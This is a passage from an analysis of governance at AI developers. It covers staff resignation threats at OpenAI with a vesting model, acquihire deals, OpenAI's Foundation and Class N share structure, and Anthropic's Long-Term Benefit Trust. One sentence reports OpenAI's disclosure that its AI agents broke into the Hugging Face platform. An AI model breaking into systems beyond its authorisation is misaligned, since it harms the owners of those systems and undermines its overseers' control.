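| Customers | Individuals and businesses | At once for individuals, at renewal for many businesses | The trouble of switching | Long contracts without an exit if a named executive leaves |
| Public trust | Users, journalists, politicians | Days | Almost nothing | Nothing |

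Contracts do little to keep researchers from leaving. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids almost every agreement that would stop an employee from joining a competitor. A company can grant shares that vest, meaning that employees earn them over several years and forfeit any they haven't yet earned if they leave. Beyond that, the company mostly has to rely on people wanting to stay.

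How much each threat would hurt the person making it helps to predict which one they will use. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review. But Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and its share price fell on the news of Altman's dismissal, so cutting off the servers would have hurt Microsoft badly. A board that worried only about the servers would not have been prepared for Microsoft's offer of jobs to OpenAI's staff, which did Microsoft far less harm and protected much of what it had paid for.

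Before they vote, directors need to protect anything that could disappear faster than they can establish the facts. OpenAI's staff were circulating their letter three days after Altman's dismissal, while WilmerHale's investigation of his conduct took about three months.

It also helps to sort the finished table by name. In November 2023 Microsoft would have appeared three times, as the supplier of computing power, a major source of funds, and a possible employer for the researchers. It had no vote on the board, but Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) later assumed that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since first investing in 2019. The CMA made that assumption in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision about another deal, before it had finished examining the OpenAI partnership itself.

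### Why access can matter more than ownership

Economists used to explain power inside a company mainly by ownership. Whoever owns the machines can decide who uses them, and so can tell the people who need them what to do. *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (Rajan and Zingales, 1998) argues that access to a critical resource, which may be a machine, an idea or another person, can be a better way than ownership to give people power. The company can choose who gets access at the start. Someone who then works closely with the resource develops skills that are especially valuable in combination with it. The company cannot take these skills back, and the person can threaten to withdraw them.

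Rajan and Zingales, writing about incentives, thought access motivated people better than ownership because an employee gains power from access only by investing in the right skills, while ownership can weaken the incentive to specialise. The same reasoning explains how owners can lose a boardroom fight. When Maurice Saatchi left the advertising company he had built with his brother, many of its key executives and some of its important clients went with him. The shareholders still owned the company, but it had lost much of what made it valuable.

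Researchers at an AGI developer depend on a large computing cluster, unpublished methods and their colleagues. A researcher who leaves alone may lose all three. Researchers who leave together keep their colleagues and much of their shared know-how, and an employer with enough computing power can replace the cluster. A board that withstands a series of individual resignations can therefore still give in when researchers resign as a group.

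Legal scholars approached AI companies through the related idea of "amoral drift". The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term in 2017 for the tendency of listed companies to drop their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a company at a high price, planning to raise its profits by polluting. A shareholder may dislike the plan, but she knows that her few shares will not decide the outcome, so she takes the money. The directors can foresee this, and to keep their seats they may make the company pollute before any bid, which leaves the bidder with nothing to gain.

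Hart and Zingales suggested defences that move power away from ordinary shareholders, such as shares with unequal votes and boards like those of charitable foundations. OpenAI and Anthropic adopted structures of this general kind. In the weeks after the OpenAI crisis, Tallarita's *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) first applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) reports his conclusion that even inventive corporate governance could not replace government control of catastrophic risks for long.

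*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* goes further and argues that the companies defended themselves against the wrong people, weakening shareholders but giving large stakes to employees and technology suppliers. It calls these groups "superstakeholders" because they want profit as much as any investor does and can also cripple the company by leaving. Fear of layoffs might make an ordinary employee wary of a risky strategy, but a skilled AI developer can find another job quickly, so this fear does little to offset the attraction of a rising share price.

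The argument fits what happened at OpenAI, although the chapter's account of the crisis is openly speculative. It also conflates a group's ability to cripple a company with its motive for doing so. The ability comes from being hard to replace, and a person can have it without owning shares. Staff of the supermarket chain Market Basket, who did not own the company, helped force the return of a dismissed chief executive in 2014. Directors should therefore record what each group could do separately from why it might want to.

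### How a threat to resign becomes credible

Most employees would at first lose a great deal by resigning, so a threat of mass resignation becomes credible in steps. Staff with unsold shares have wealth tied to the company's future, and a pending sale gives them a date by which they expect to cash in some of it. If a dismissal endangers the sale, they can lose money even if they keep their jobs. At OpenAI, some outside investors were pulling out of the staff share sale and considering valuing the company's shares at zero. When a rival then offers to hire everyone, employees have much less to lose by leaving. Each employee who signs the threat also makes signing safer for the next, because the company cannot punish most of its workforce and a job there is worth less if the others go.

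Suppose an employee has shares worth $2 million on paper, and half of them have vested. If she leaves, she keeps the vested half and forfeits the rest. The share price falls in proportion to departures, so if 30% of the staff leave, it falls by 30%. Salaries are the same everywhere, but another company would give her $400,000 in cash or shares to join, until a rival offers to replace the full $1 million she would forfeit.

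| Her choice | Her wealth with the ordinary offer | Her wealth with the matching offer |
|---|---|---|
| Stay, and nobody else leaves | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Leave alone | $1.4 million | $2.0 million |
| Stay while 90% of staff leave | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Leave with 90% of staff | $0.5 million | $1.1 million |

With the ordinary offer, leaving alone costs her $600,000, but staying behind after nearly everyone has gone is worse still. The point at which leaving becomes better is easy to find. Her vested shares are worth the same whether she stays or goes, so they drop out of the comparison. She gains the outside offer, *W*, and gives up her unvested shares, *U*, at whatever price they have after a share *s* of the staff has left. Leaving is better when *W* > *U*(1 − *s*), or

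*s* > 1 − *W*/*U*.

With *W* at $400,000 and *U* at $1 million, the threshold is 60%.

An employee who signs a letter says she will leave only if the board refuses to give way. If the board gives way, we assume that the shares recover and that she benefits whether or not she signed. Her signature is one of hundreds and hardly affects the board's decision. So if she means to keep her word, she should sign once she expects at least 60% of her colleagues to sign, however likely she thinks the board is to give way. She is like a small shareholder facing a takeover bid, who also decides for herself because she cannot decide for the company.

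The matching offer cuts the threshold to zero because she no longer loses anything by leaving alone. If at least one colleague also leaves, she is better off leaving than staying.

Before the matching offer arrives, the directors will find it hard to judge whether the staff would really leave, because that depends on what employees expect one another to do. If all the staff were like her and all of them left, each would end up with $400,000 instead of $2 million, so the directors could reasonably call the threat a bluff. But if most employees expect most others to go, each of them does better by going, even though together they would have done better by staying. A public count of signatures changes those expectations by the hour.

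In a real company, employees have different thresholds. Those with little unvested stock can sign early, and their names may persuade people with more to lose. Suppose 30% of the staff would forfeit $400,000 or less and can sign without waiting for anyone. Their signatures would be enough to persuade colleagues who would forfeit up to about $570,000, but if no one's loss falls between those two amounts, the letter stalls at 30%. A rival company can remove this obstacle by covering everyone's losses.

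### What moves the threshold

Companies control several of the terms in this calculation. The table changes one assumption at a time and otherwise keeps the ordinary $400,000 offer.

| Change | Share of staff at which signing becomes better |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Three-quarters of her shares are unvested, instead of half | 73% |
| Only a quarter of her shares are unvested | 20% |
| The board's refusal delays the share sale indefinitely, and she values all her shares at half price | 20% |
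| Buyers guarantee to take $200,000 of her vested shares at full price, but only if she stays | 75% |
| She expects to lose $100,000 if the chief executive returns and she has not signed, and thinks his return as likely as not | 50% |

For a board choosing when to act, the share sale matters most in practice. Unvested shares are a weaker reason for staff to stay if the sale is delayed indefinitely, and a stronger one if it is certain to go ahead for current staff. The directors could wait until a sale has closed, or get the buyers to commit in advance to going ahead under a different chief executive. Buyers might refuse or charge heavily for that promise, and asking them could reveal the plan.

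Slower vesting also raises the threshold, but it keeps more of employees' wealth tied up in the company, which gives them more reason to resist any decision that lowers its value. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* discusses ways to change employees' incentives instead. A company could grant shares whose final number depends on its safety record over a period such as three years. The chapter suggests having an outside referee measure safety, because a board that had itself drifted might adjust the measure. Three years is also short compared with risks that may take decades to appear.

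Another proposal is to pay staff in cash and raise money through bonds that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals. Few investors would want such bonds. In the example, an employee paid only in cash would have less reason to care whether the chief executive returns, but she would also lose no shares by leaving, so any outside offer might tempt her.

The example leaves out friendship, visas, belief in the mission and the chance that people sign without meaning to leave. The last could matter a lot. OpenAI's directors never learned how many of the 745 people who signed would have gone to Microsoft, because the dispute was settled first.

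### Inflection AI and the companies left behind

Four months later Microsoft did hire most of another AI company's staff. Inflection AI, founded in 2022 by Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and the former OpenAI director Reid Hoffman, built its own models and a chatbot called Pi. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and several colleagues, and the CMA later found that almost the whole team had moved.

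Microsoft made individual job offers to Inflection's staff and paid for a non-exclusive licence to its technology instead of buying the company. Inflection could therefore keep using and selling the technology. In a separate agreement, Microsoft paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring. It also increased an existing line of credit and lent some of the former staff back to Inflection to keep things running during a transition period. CNA's *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* puts the deal at $650 million.

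Inflection still existed as a company, with its own shares and intellectual property. It appointed a new chief executive on the day of the announcement, shifted its focus to business customers, and in August began to limit how much free users could talk to Pi. Everything a governance document normally protects was intact, but the people who had built the models now worked for Microsoft.

Microsoft told the CMA that hiring Inflection's team was ordinary recruitment. It said that people had resigned individually, that no minimum number had to accept its offers, and that some had stayed or gone elsewhere. The CMA disagreed, reasoning that the team was at the core of the business because AI technology goes out of date quickly without people who can develop it. It held that acquiring the team and its know-how would have been enough by itself to count as acquiring a business. It then cleared the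 deal because Inflection had been too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

Inflection's leaders agreed to all this, so the case does not prove that staff can leave as easily when their board objects. Microsoft said it took the licence so that its new employees could use their know-how without risking a lawsuit. A hostile board could refuse the licence and keep its legal claims as a bargaining tool. The board's position would be weaker if the new employer already had a licence to the technology, as a large investor or cloud supplier might. Directors should find out before a crisis who holds such licences.

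Deals of this kind have since grown much larger. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay Poolside, a start-up that builds AI for programming, $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to its model-building software, and to offer jobs to 109 of its staff. Nvidia also invested $1 billion in the remaining company, where the three founders are staying. *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) reports that Poolside told its investors the deal was "not an acquisition" and "not an acquihire". Poolside plans to pass the $6 billion on to its investors by the end of 2027.

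Nvidia paid the chip start-up Groq $20 billion in December 2025 for its technology and top engineers. In August 2026, Dina notes, investors valued what remained of the company at $3.5 billion. The figures are not strictly comparable, since Groq kept the right to use its technology, but they suggest that little of a company's value may remain in the part its board still governs. Mondaq's *US Antitrust Regulators Concerned With "acqui-hiring" In The Tech Sector* describes what such deals leave behind as "effectively a shell company".

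A charter may require a special vote to merge or sell the company, but a deal in which another company licenses its technology and offers its staff jobs may be neither a merger nor a sale. To cover such a deal, the charter would have to require the same vote for licensing core technology and for giving up claims over hiring, though staff could still leave.

Competition law could eventually slow these moves. The chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission said in January 2026 that the agency was beginning to examine them, although CNA noted that regulators had not yet unwound any. The legal writer David Wong argues that skilled people count as an asset under US merger law, according to National Law Review's *AI Acqui-Hires and Antitrust*. If courts agreed and regulators required advance clearance, a rival could not promise to hire a whole workforce within days. Review after the event would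 help less. The CMA, for example, reached its decision on Inflection almost six months after the staff had moved.

### Should staff be able to overrule a board?

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School argue that investors fund OpenAI and Anthropic but do not have the final say on how management balances profit against the mission (reported in Governance Intelligence, *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of 'self-appointed mission guardians'*, 2026). If investors cannot correct a mistaken board, perhaps it is fortunate that employees, who know the company well, can. On this view, the 2023 staff letter at OpenAI stopped four board members from wrecking the company on thin evidence.

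Much of this is right, and a structure that made directors immune to their staff would be dangerous. But a mass threat to resign is a poor way to find out whether a board is mistaken. In the worked example, an employee who expects enough signatures does better by signing, whether or not she thinks the dismissal was justified. Even the 97% signing rate at OpenAI is therefore weak evidence that the directors were wrong.

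Early signatures are better evidence than late ones. Someone who signs when few others have, with no matching offer, is risking $600,000 in the example and presumably believes in the cause. The directors should look at who signed first and what they knew, as well as the total.

Staff are also likely to put more pressure on a board that threatens the company's value than on one that neglects safety. Employees with large stakes have a financial reason to resist a board that dismisses a successful chief executive or halts a profitable product, but not one that lets a dangerous product through. Those who object on safety grounds can leave, as the founders of Anthropic left OpenAI, but then the company loses some of the people most likely to object next time.

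A board could keep the useful part of this check by polling staff confidentially after it has explained its decision. If the poll recorded no names and showed no running count, employees would have less reason to fear retaliation or follow the crowd. They would still be free to resign, and some might vote for whatever protected their shares. But the directors would know better how many people thought the decision was wrong, and could reconsider it before a rival offered everyone a job.

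## Putting a nonprofit in control: OpenAI since October 2025

Most of the directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats in November 2023, but the nonprofit kept its legal control of OpenAI's business. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end that control. Under the plan, a new public benefit corporation would have run the business, and the nonprofit would have held a minority stake and hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit's directors would have had no more say over the chief executive than any other minority shareholder.

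### How two states changed the plan

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had opened a review in October 2024, when news of the conversion came out. Delaware law makes her the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in his state, and his office was also asking about the plan. The Markup (2025) reported that critics feared the conversion would set a precedent for start-ups to enjoy a charity's tax advantages and later turn into ordinary businesses.

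In May 2025, OpenAI conceded that the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI (2025) wrote to Bonta's office that the nonprofit's board had decided this after talks with both attorneys general. But the decision left a large gap in protection for the mission. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, objected that even if the nonprofit appointed every director, they might still trade the mission against profit unless the new company's charter forbade it.

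The states closed part of that gap before agreeing in October 2025 not to object to the restructuring. They had some leverage because half of a $40 billion investment from SoftBank depended on it. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must now consider only the mission, while the usual duty to balance interests applies to everything else. The table draws on the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

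| | Until October 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Over management of the whole business | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints and can remove directors; can halt a release on safety grounds |
| Mission ahead of profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Special say over AGI once it exists | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profit above the investors' caps | Perhaps 9–19% | 26%, plus a warrant |

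### The Foundation's special shares

The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group. The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares, Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors for as long as the Foundation holds these shares, and can also remove them. OpenAI's *Our structure* adds that the Foundation can replace them "at any time". Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up these shares.

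The memorandum gives the Foundation the sole power to appoint directors, but not the sole power to remove them. Not For Private Gain identifies a clause in the company's charter that lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation would choose the replacements.

Such a revolt would be hard to organise. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft roughly 27%, and staff, former staff and other investors the remaining 47%. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, it would take about 90% of the other shareholders' votes to pass, so Microsoft and nearly all the rest would have to vote for it. New share issues weaken the Foundation's position a little. Not For Private Gain (2026) estimates that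 a funding round in March 2026 may have cut its stake to 22.3%, in which case the others would need about 86%.

Certain decisions also need the Foundation's written approval, including a sale of the company, a change to its mission and, with some exceptions, any new shares that carry a vote on directors. These approvals protect the Foundation's place at the top of the structure but don't give it a say in most business decisions.

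The Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI Group was worth about $130 billion at closing. The warrant gives it more shares if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards the Foundation for favouring speed over caution. The concern is fair, but the warrant only adds to a conflict that the stake already creates, because a charity with $130 billion in one company has a strong reason to want that company to grow.

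Microsoft cannot appoint a director, since that power belongs to the Foundation. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology may matter more. Those rights used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could keep AGI off the market if it thought that was best for humanity. The terms agreed in October 2025 removed that exclusion.

### What the attorneys general can enforce

The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a cut in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The 21 days start only when the notice is complete. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal and charge the Foundation for them. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior company executives must be available four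 times a year. Either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone.

The notice gives the state time to react but no veto, so the attorney general would have to go to court to block a transaction. He could also sue over the Foundation directors' own duties. Not For Private Gain reads this as covering directors who keep people on the company's board who are undermining the mission. Jennings has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

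Lawsuits are slow compared with a boardroom crisis. California's list of actions that require 21 days' notice doesn't include dismissing a chief executive or replacing a few directors, so the Foundation can do either without waiting, and the attorneys general may hear about it afterwards. Delaware's summary also mentions advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might be broad enough to cover removing much of the company's board. A careful board would ask Jennings' office what the phrase covers before a crisis.

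Much of the compliance is hard to check from outside. In September 2026 the campaign Not For Private Gain reviewed each commitment and marked many "presumed compliant" because OpenAI had published nothing either way. The company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, but had not yet done so. The campaign also found no sign that the Foundation had its own chief executive or staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The memorandum is an agreement between the state and the nonprofit, but a deputy general counsel at OpenAI's operating company signed it for the nonprofit. This is not improper, but it raises the question of whose lawyers would advise the Foundation if it came into conflict with the company's management.

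Elon Musk, who co-founded and funded OpenAI, tried to enforce the nonprofit's purpose through a private lawsuit accusing the company and Altman of betraying its founding principles. A federal judge dismissed some of his claims in spring 2025 and sent others to trial, the Associated Press (2025) reported. A jury rejected those claims in May 2026. The verdict left the new structure in place, with the two attorneys general as the main outside enforcers of the nonprofit's duties.

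Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the trial that the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain takes this as a sign that the Foundation's leaders have lost sight of its role in overseeing the company. Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may not support that conclusion. Still, "grantmaking organization" is a strange description of a body that can dismiss the company's whole board.

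### Eleven directors, nine of them on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. Both attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers.

OpenAI had agreed with the states that within a year at least one director besides Kolter would serve only on the Foundation's board. It had written on its structure page that a current director would make the "transition", which would have meant leaving the company's board. It recruited Christiano instead, so nobody had to leave. Two months earlier, it had added two bank executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. Between June and September 2026, the number of directors on both boards rose from seven to nine, while the number serving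 only on the Foundation's board rose from one to two.

Christiano is well qualified for the board. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later evaluated models for the US government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices by joining. The OpenAI Foundation said in its announcement that people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions" make its governance stronger.

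*OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment published a year after the settlement, finds that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It notes that Christiano joined the board about six weeks before the deadline, soon after OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The timing looks convenient, but it doesn't show how he will vote. A better argument is that two directors out of 11 can't pass anything on their own.

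The shared directors' business ties add to the concern. Before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain found that six of the ten Foundation directors had commercial links to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo's company Quora is a major customer, as are the two banks. *OpenAI Report Card* also cites OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, signed about two months after the settlement, when Altman and D'Angelo both held Cerebras shares. OpenAI Group must have a majority of independent directors, but its own board judges who is independent.

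OpenAI says its nonprofit and its company share directors to avoid "fragmented governance", and the old board's dependence on Altman for information partly supports that reasoning. People who sit on the company's board read its papers and question its managers, so they should notice trouble earlier than the directors of an isolated charity would.

But the Foundation is supposed to correct the company's board when that board goes wrong, and because the two boards share nine directors, it would mostly be correcting its own members. Not For Private Gain goes further, arguing that if most of the directors are loyal to the company first, the Class N shares mainly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft, much as special shares entrench founders at other companies.

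Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But with so many directors on both boards, she said, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." She is right on both counts, because the states preserved real powers for the nonprofit but left them largely with people who also run the business.

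Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) describes a coalition of more than 60 Californian nonprofits that asked for OpenAI's assets to go to an independent charity instead. The precedent was Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that had started as a nonprofit. An independent charity would not have divided loyalties, but it would have no control over the technology if it received only money.

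A less drastic option is for four of the shared directors to take the same role as Kolter and Christiano, who can observe the company's board without owing a duty to its shareholders. Six of the Foundation's 11 directors would then serve only the Foundation. The settlement sets a minimum number of such directors but no maximum, so the Foundation could do this at any time.

### Dismissing the chief executive today

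The board of OpenAI Group has the power to dismiss Altman. According to an expert witness for Musk, whose analysis is reported in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), bylaws adopted in October 2025 require two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors to vote for his dismissal. Before that, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough.

If the nine shared directors make up the whole company board, Altman is the only employee on it, which leaves eight directors whose votes count. Removing him takes two-thirds of those votes, which rounds up to six, so three directors can keep him in office. Kolter and Christiano, the two with no duty to the company's shareholders, have no vote. No published rule requires directors to stand aside because their own companies do business with OpenAI.

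The Foundation offers a second route, because it can change who sits on the company's board. Suppose the Foundation decides by a simple majority of its 11 directors, and that Kolter and Christiano support the dismissal.

| Non-employee company directors in favour | Votes at the Foundation | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Six or more of eight | Not needed | Dismiss Altman at a company board meeting |
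| Five | Seven of 11 | Have the Foundation remove one opponent, which leaves five votes out of seven |
| Four | Six of 11 | Have the Foundation remove two opponents and appoint one supporter, which also makes five out of seven |
| Three | Five of 11 | Nothing, unless they win another vote |

So the two-thirds rule is weaker than it looks. Four of the eight directors could get round it with Kolter's and Christiano's help, even though four votes are well short of two-thirds on the company's board. Four votes out of six would be exactly two-thirds, but the four would still need the extra appointment to reach a quorum, because Delaware's default rule requires five directors to be present on a nine-seat board, and Altman and the remaining opponents could stay away.

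The new company director could even be Christiano. The settlement requires the safety committee's chair and one other director to serve only the Foundation, and either of the two directors just removed from the company's board could now be that other director. Kolter could not take the company seat while he chairs the committee.

Nothing in the settlement stops the Foundation from replacing a company board made up of its own directors. Doing so would be uncomfortable, since the people removed would still sit on the Foundation's board. They might also ask a court to rule that the move abused the two-thirds rule. The Foundation could answer that OpenAI has always said the power to replace directors can be used at any time.

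A six-to-five majority is also easy to lose. Altman sits on the Foundation's board, and whether he must recuse himself there matters more after the dismissal than before it. Six votes are a majority with or without his. But if one of the six then changed sides, as Ilya Sutskever did in 2023, Altman's own vote would give his side a six-to-five majority, and his supporters could restore the old company board. If he couldn't vote, the board would be tied five to five and the dismissal would stand.

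The structure page, the memorandum and Delaware's summary omit several of the facts that would settle such a fight. They don't give the Foundation's voting rules, or say whether it can still remove its own directors without warning, as it could in 2023. They also don't say whether dismissing a chief executive can count as a "safety and security" issue. If it does, the company's directors may consider only the mission. If it doesn't, they must also weigh the shareholders' losses. Dismissing a chief executive who misled the board about a safety test would probably fall under the first rule, but the case would be much harder if the chief executive had misled the board about many things, only some of them related to safety.

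Microsoft could do little through its votes. Even with the support of nearly all the other shareholders, it could remove only three of the nine company directors in a year, and the Foundation would name their successors. It has far more power outside the boardroom, because it could offer jobs to OpenAI's staff, as it did in 2023, and already has rights to OpenAI's technology. The contracts between the two companies determine how much it could do with those rights during a dispute, and whether a change of chief executive would affect Microsoft's other commitments.

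OpenAI's staff can still leave together. The restructuring changed which board they would be defying and how many votes a dismissal takes, but it gave the Foundation no new leverage over researchers.

### The delayed share offering

OpenAI planned to list its shares in the second half of 2026 and filed confidentially with US regulators, but by June it was leaning towards 2027. Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion and had called anything lower a "nonstarter", according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion*. His advisers were nervous about the fall in SpaceX's shares after it listed. OpenAI had also lost $38.5 billion in 2025 on revenue of about $13 billion, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI to delay IPO until 2027*, which draws on the same reporting.

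In September, safety became part of the explanation for the delay. Altman announced that OpenAI was pausing its plans to go public, and *OpenAI Won't Go Public This Year Amid Rising Fears About AI* (Barmann, 2026) connected the decision with growing public alarm about the technology. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reported that Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI would not rush. Price and safety are compatible explanations, and OpenAI gave up little by citing safety because it had already put off its listing over price.

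Investors may press for changes before they buy. *OpenAI Report Card* says that ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look into Altman's business dealings ahead of the offering. Some investors may also dislike shares that give them no say in appointing directors, although Anthropic's listing suggests that many others will tolerate them.

A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. The Class N shares keep their powers until the Foundation's board gives them up or agrees to weaken them, and the board must notify California 21 days before agreeing to weaken them. Nine of the board's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company that would be selling the shares. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers, and the safety committee's contractual rights, will survive an offering.

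## Giving a trust the power to choose directors: Anthropic

Anthropic also has a separate body above its board, but the two overlap in membership much less than at OpenAI. None of the four current trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a company director. The trustees choose most of the directors. The seven founders hold most of the ordinary shareholder votes and use them to choose the rest, so the outcome of a leadership conflict would depend heavily on whether the founders and the trustees agreed.

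### The design of 2023

The documents for Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would start electing directors in 2023. When Anthropic announced the trust, it said it had spent the time in between reworking the plan with outside lawyers.

The trust received its special shares, Class T, when Anthropic closed its Series C funding round. Morley and colleagues write that the trust would elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising milestones, and would have a majority within four years in any case. Investors from the Series C round onwards got a board seat of their own. Anthropic phased in the trust's power because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an experimental structure and thought a young company works best with few people to consult.

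The trust has five seats, for people with no financial interest in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures, and Paul Christiano, who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, but they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. The short terms let trustees quickly drop a weak colleague, but also let a majority drop a colleague it finds awkward.

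Trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable effort. It must also warn the trust before certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example. These are better information rights than OpenAI's directors seem to have had in 2023, but management answers the requests, and a dispute over one document could last longer than a fast-moving conflict.

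A purpose trust has no named beneficiaries who could sue its trustees. According to Morley and colleagues, the trust agreement lets the company enforce the trust, along with groups of shareholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. A critic of the trust at first suspected a loophole here, but reported in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that an independent person considered this provision normal in Delaware and relevant only if the trustees break the rules. That is reassuring about lawsuits against active trustees. But if trustees neglect the mission through inaction, only the company they oversee and the investors they are supposed to restrain could take them to court.

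### Could shareholders override the trustees?

Anthropic included what it called "failsafe" provisions, which allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic argued that nobody gets a structure like this right at the first attempt, so there had to be a way to fix it.

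*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the size of the supermajorities or shown that the trust could do anything the company's shareholders disliked. If the threshold were low, investors could remove the trust as soon as it became inconvenient.

Anthropic's charter, which became public in 2024, partly answered the objection. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the charter, which set two alternative thresholds for shareholder votes. One was 85% of all general voting power, excluding the trust's own shares. The other combined a set share of the founders' voting stock, half of the Series A preferred shares, and 75% of the votes of the other voting preferred shares. Neither counted non-voting preferred stock. Shareholders who reached either threshold also needed the votes of 75% of the board to change the charter's provisions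 on the trust.

These were high barriers. On a board of five, 75% means four directors, so once the trust had chosen three, at least two of those three would have had to agree. But the trust agreement, a separate document, could contain an easier route. On loops's reading, by September 2026 the charter no longer let shareholders override the trust at all, since even converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required its consent. Loops concluded that any means of ending the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published as of 7 October 2026.

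### Late appointments and empty seats

The trust has been slow to use its main power. By December 2023 it could already elect one of Anthropic's five directors, according to a company spokesperson in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. Jay Kreps, whom the trust had elected, joined the board in 2024, and a critic complained that the trust had left another director's seat empty. Kreps resigned in May 2026, presumably over a conflict of interest, and more than four months later the trust had not replaced him.

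The board has seven seats. Loops listed the directors on 7 October 2026, working out by elimination that Chris Liddell was the trust's choice.

| Who chose the seat before the share offering | Directors on 7 October 2026 | Who chooses it since the offering |
|---|---|---|
| Common shareholders | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei | In effect, the founders |
| Preferred shareholders | Yasmin Razavi | In effect, the founders |
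| The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one seat vacant | The trust |

The trust was also one member short when Anthropic filed for its offering on 26 October. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names four trustees. Shah, who chairs the trust, is the only one of the original five still serving. The other three trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, who joined in June 2026; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, who joined in October.

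A few months is a short time to find a director for one of the world's most valuable companies, but the trust's majority on the board is only one seat. Whenever one of its four seats is empty, the board is split evenly between three directors chosen by the trust and three others.

### The share classes since the offering

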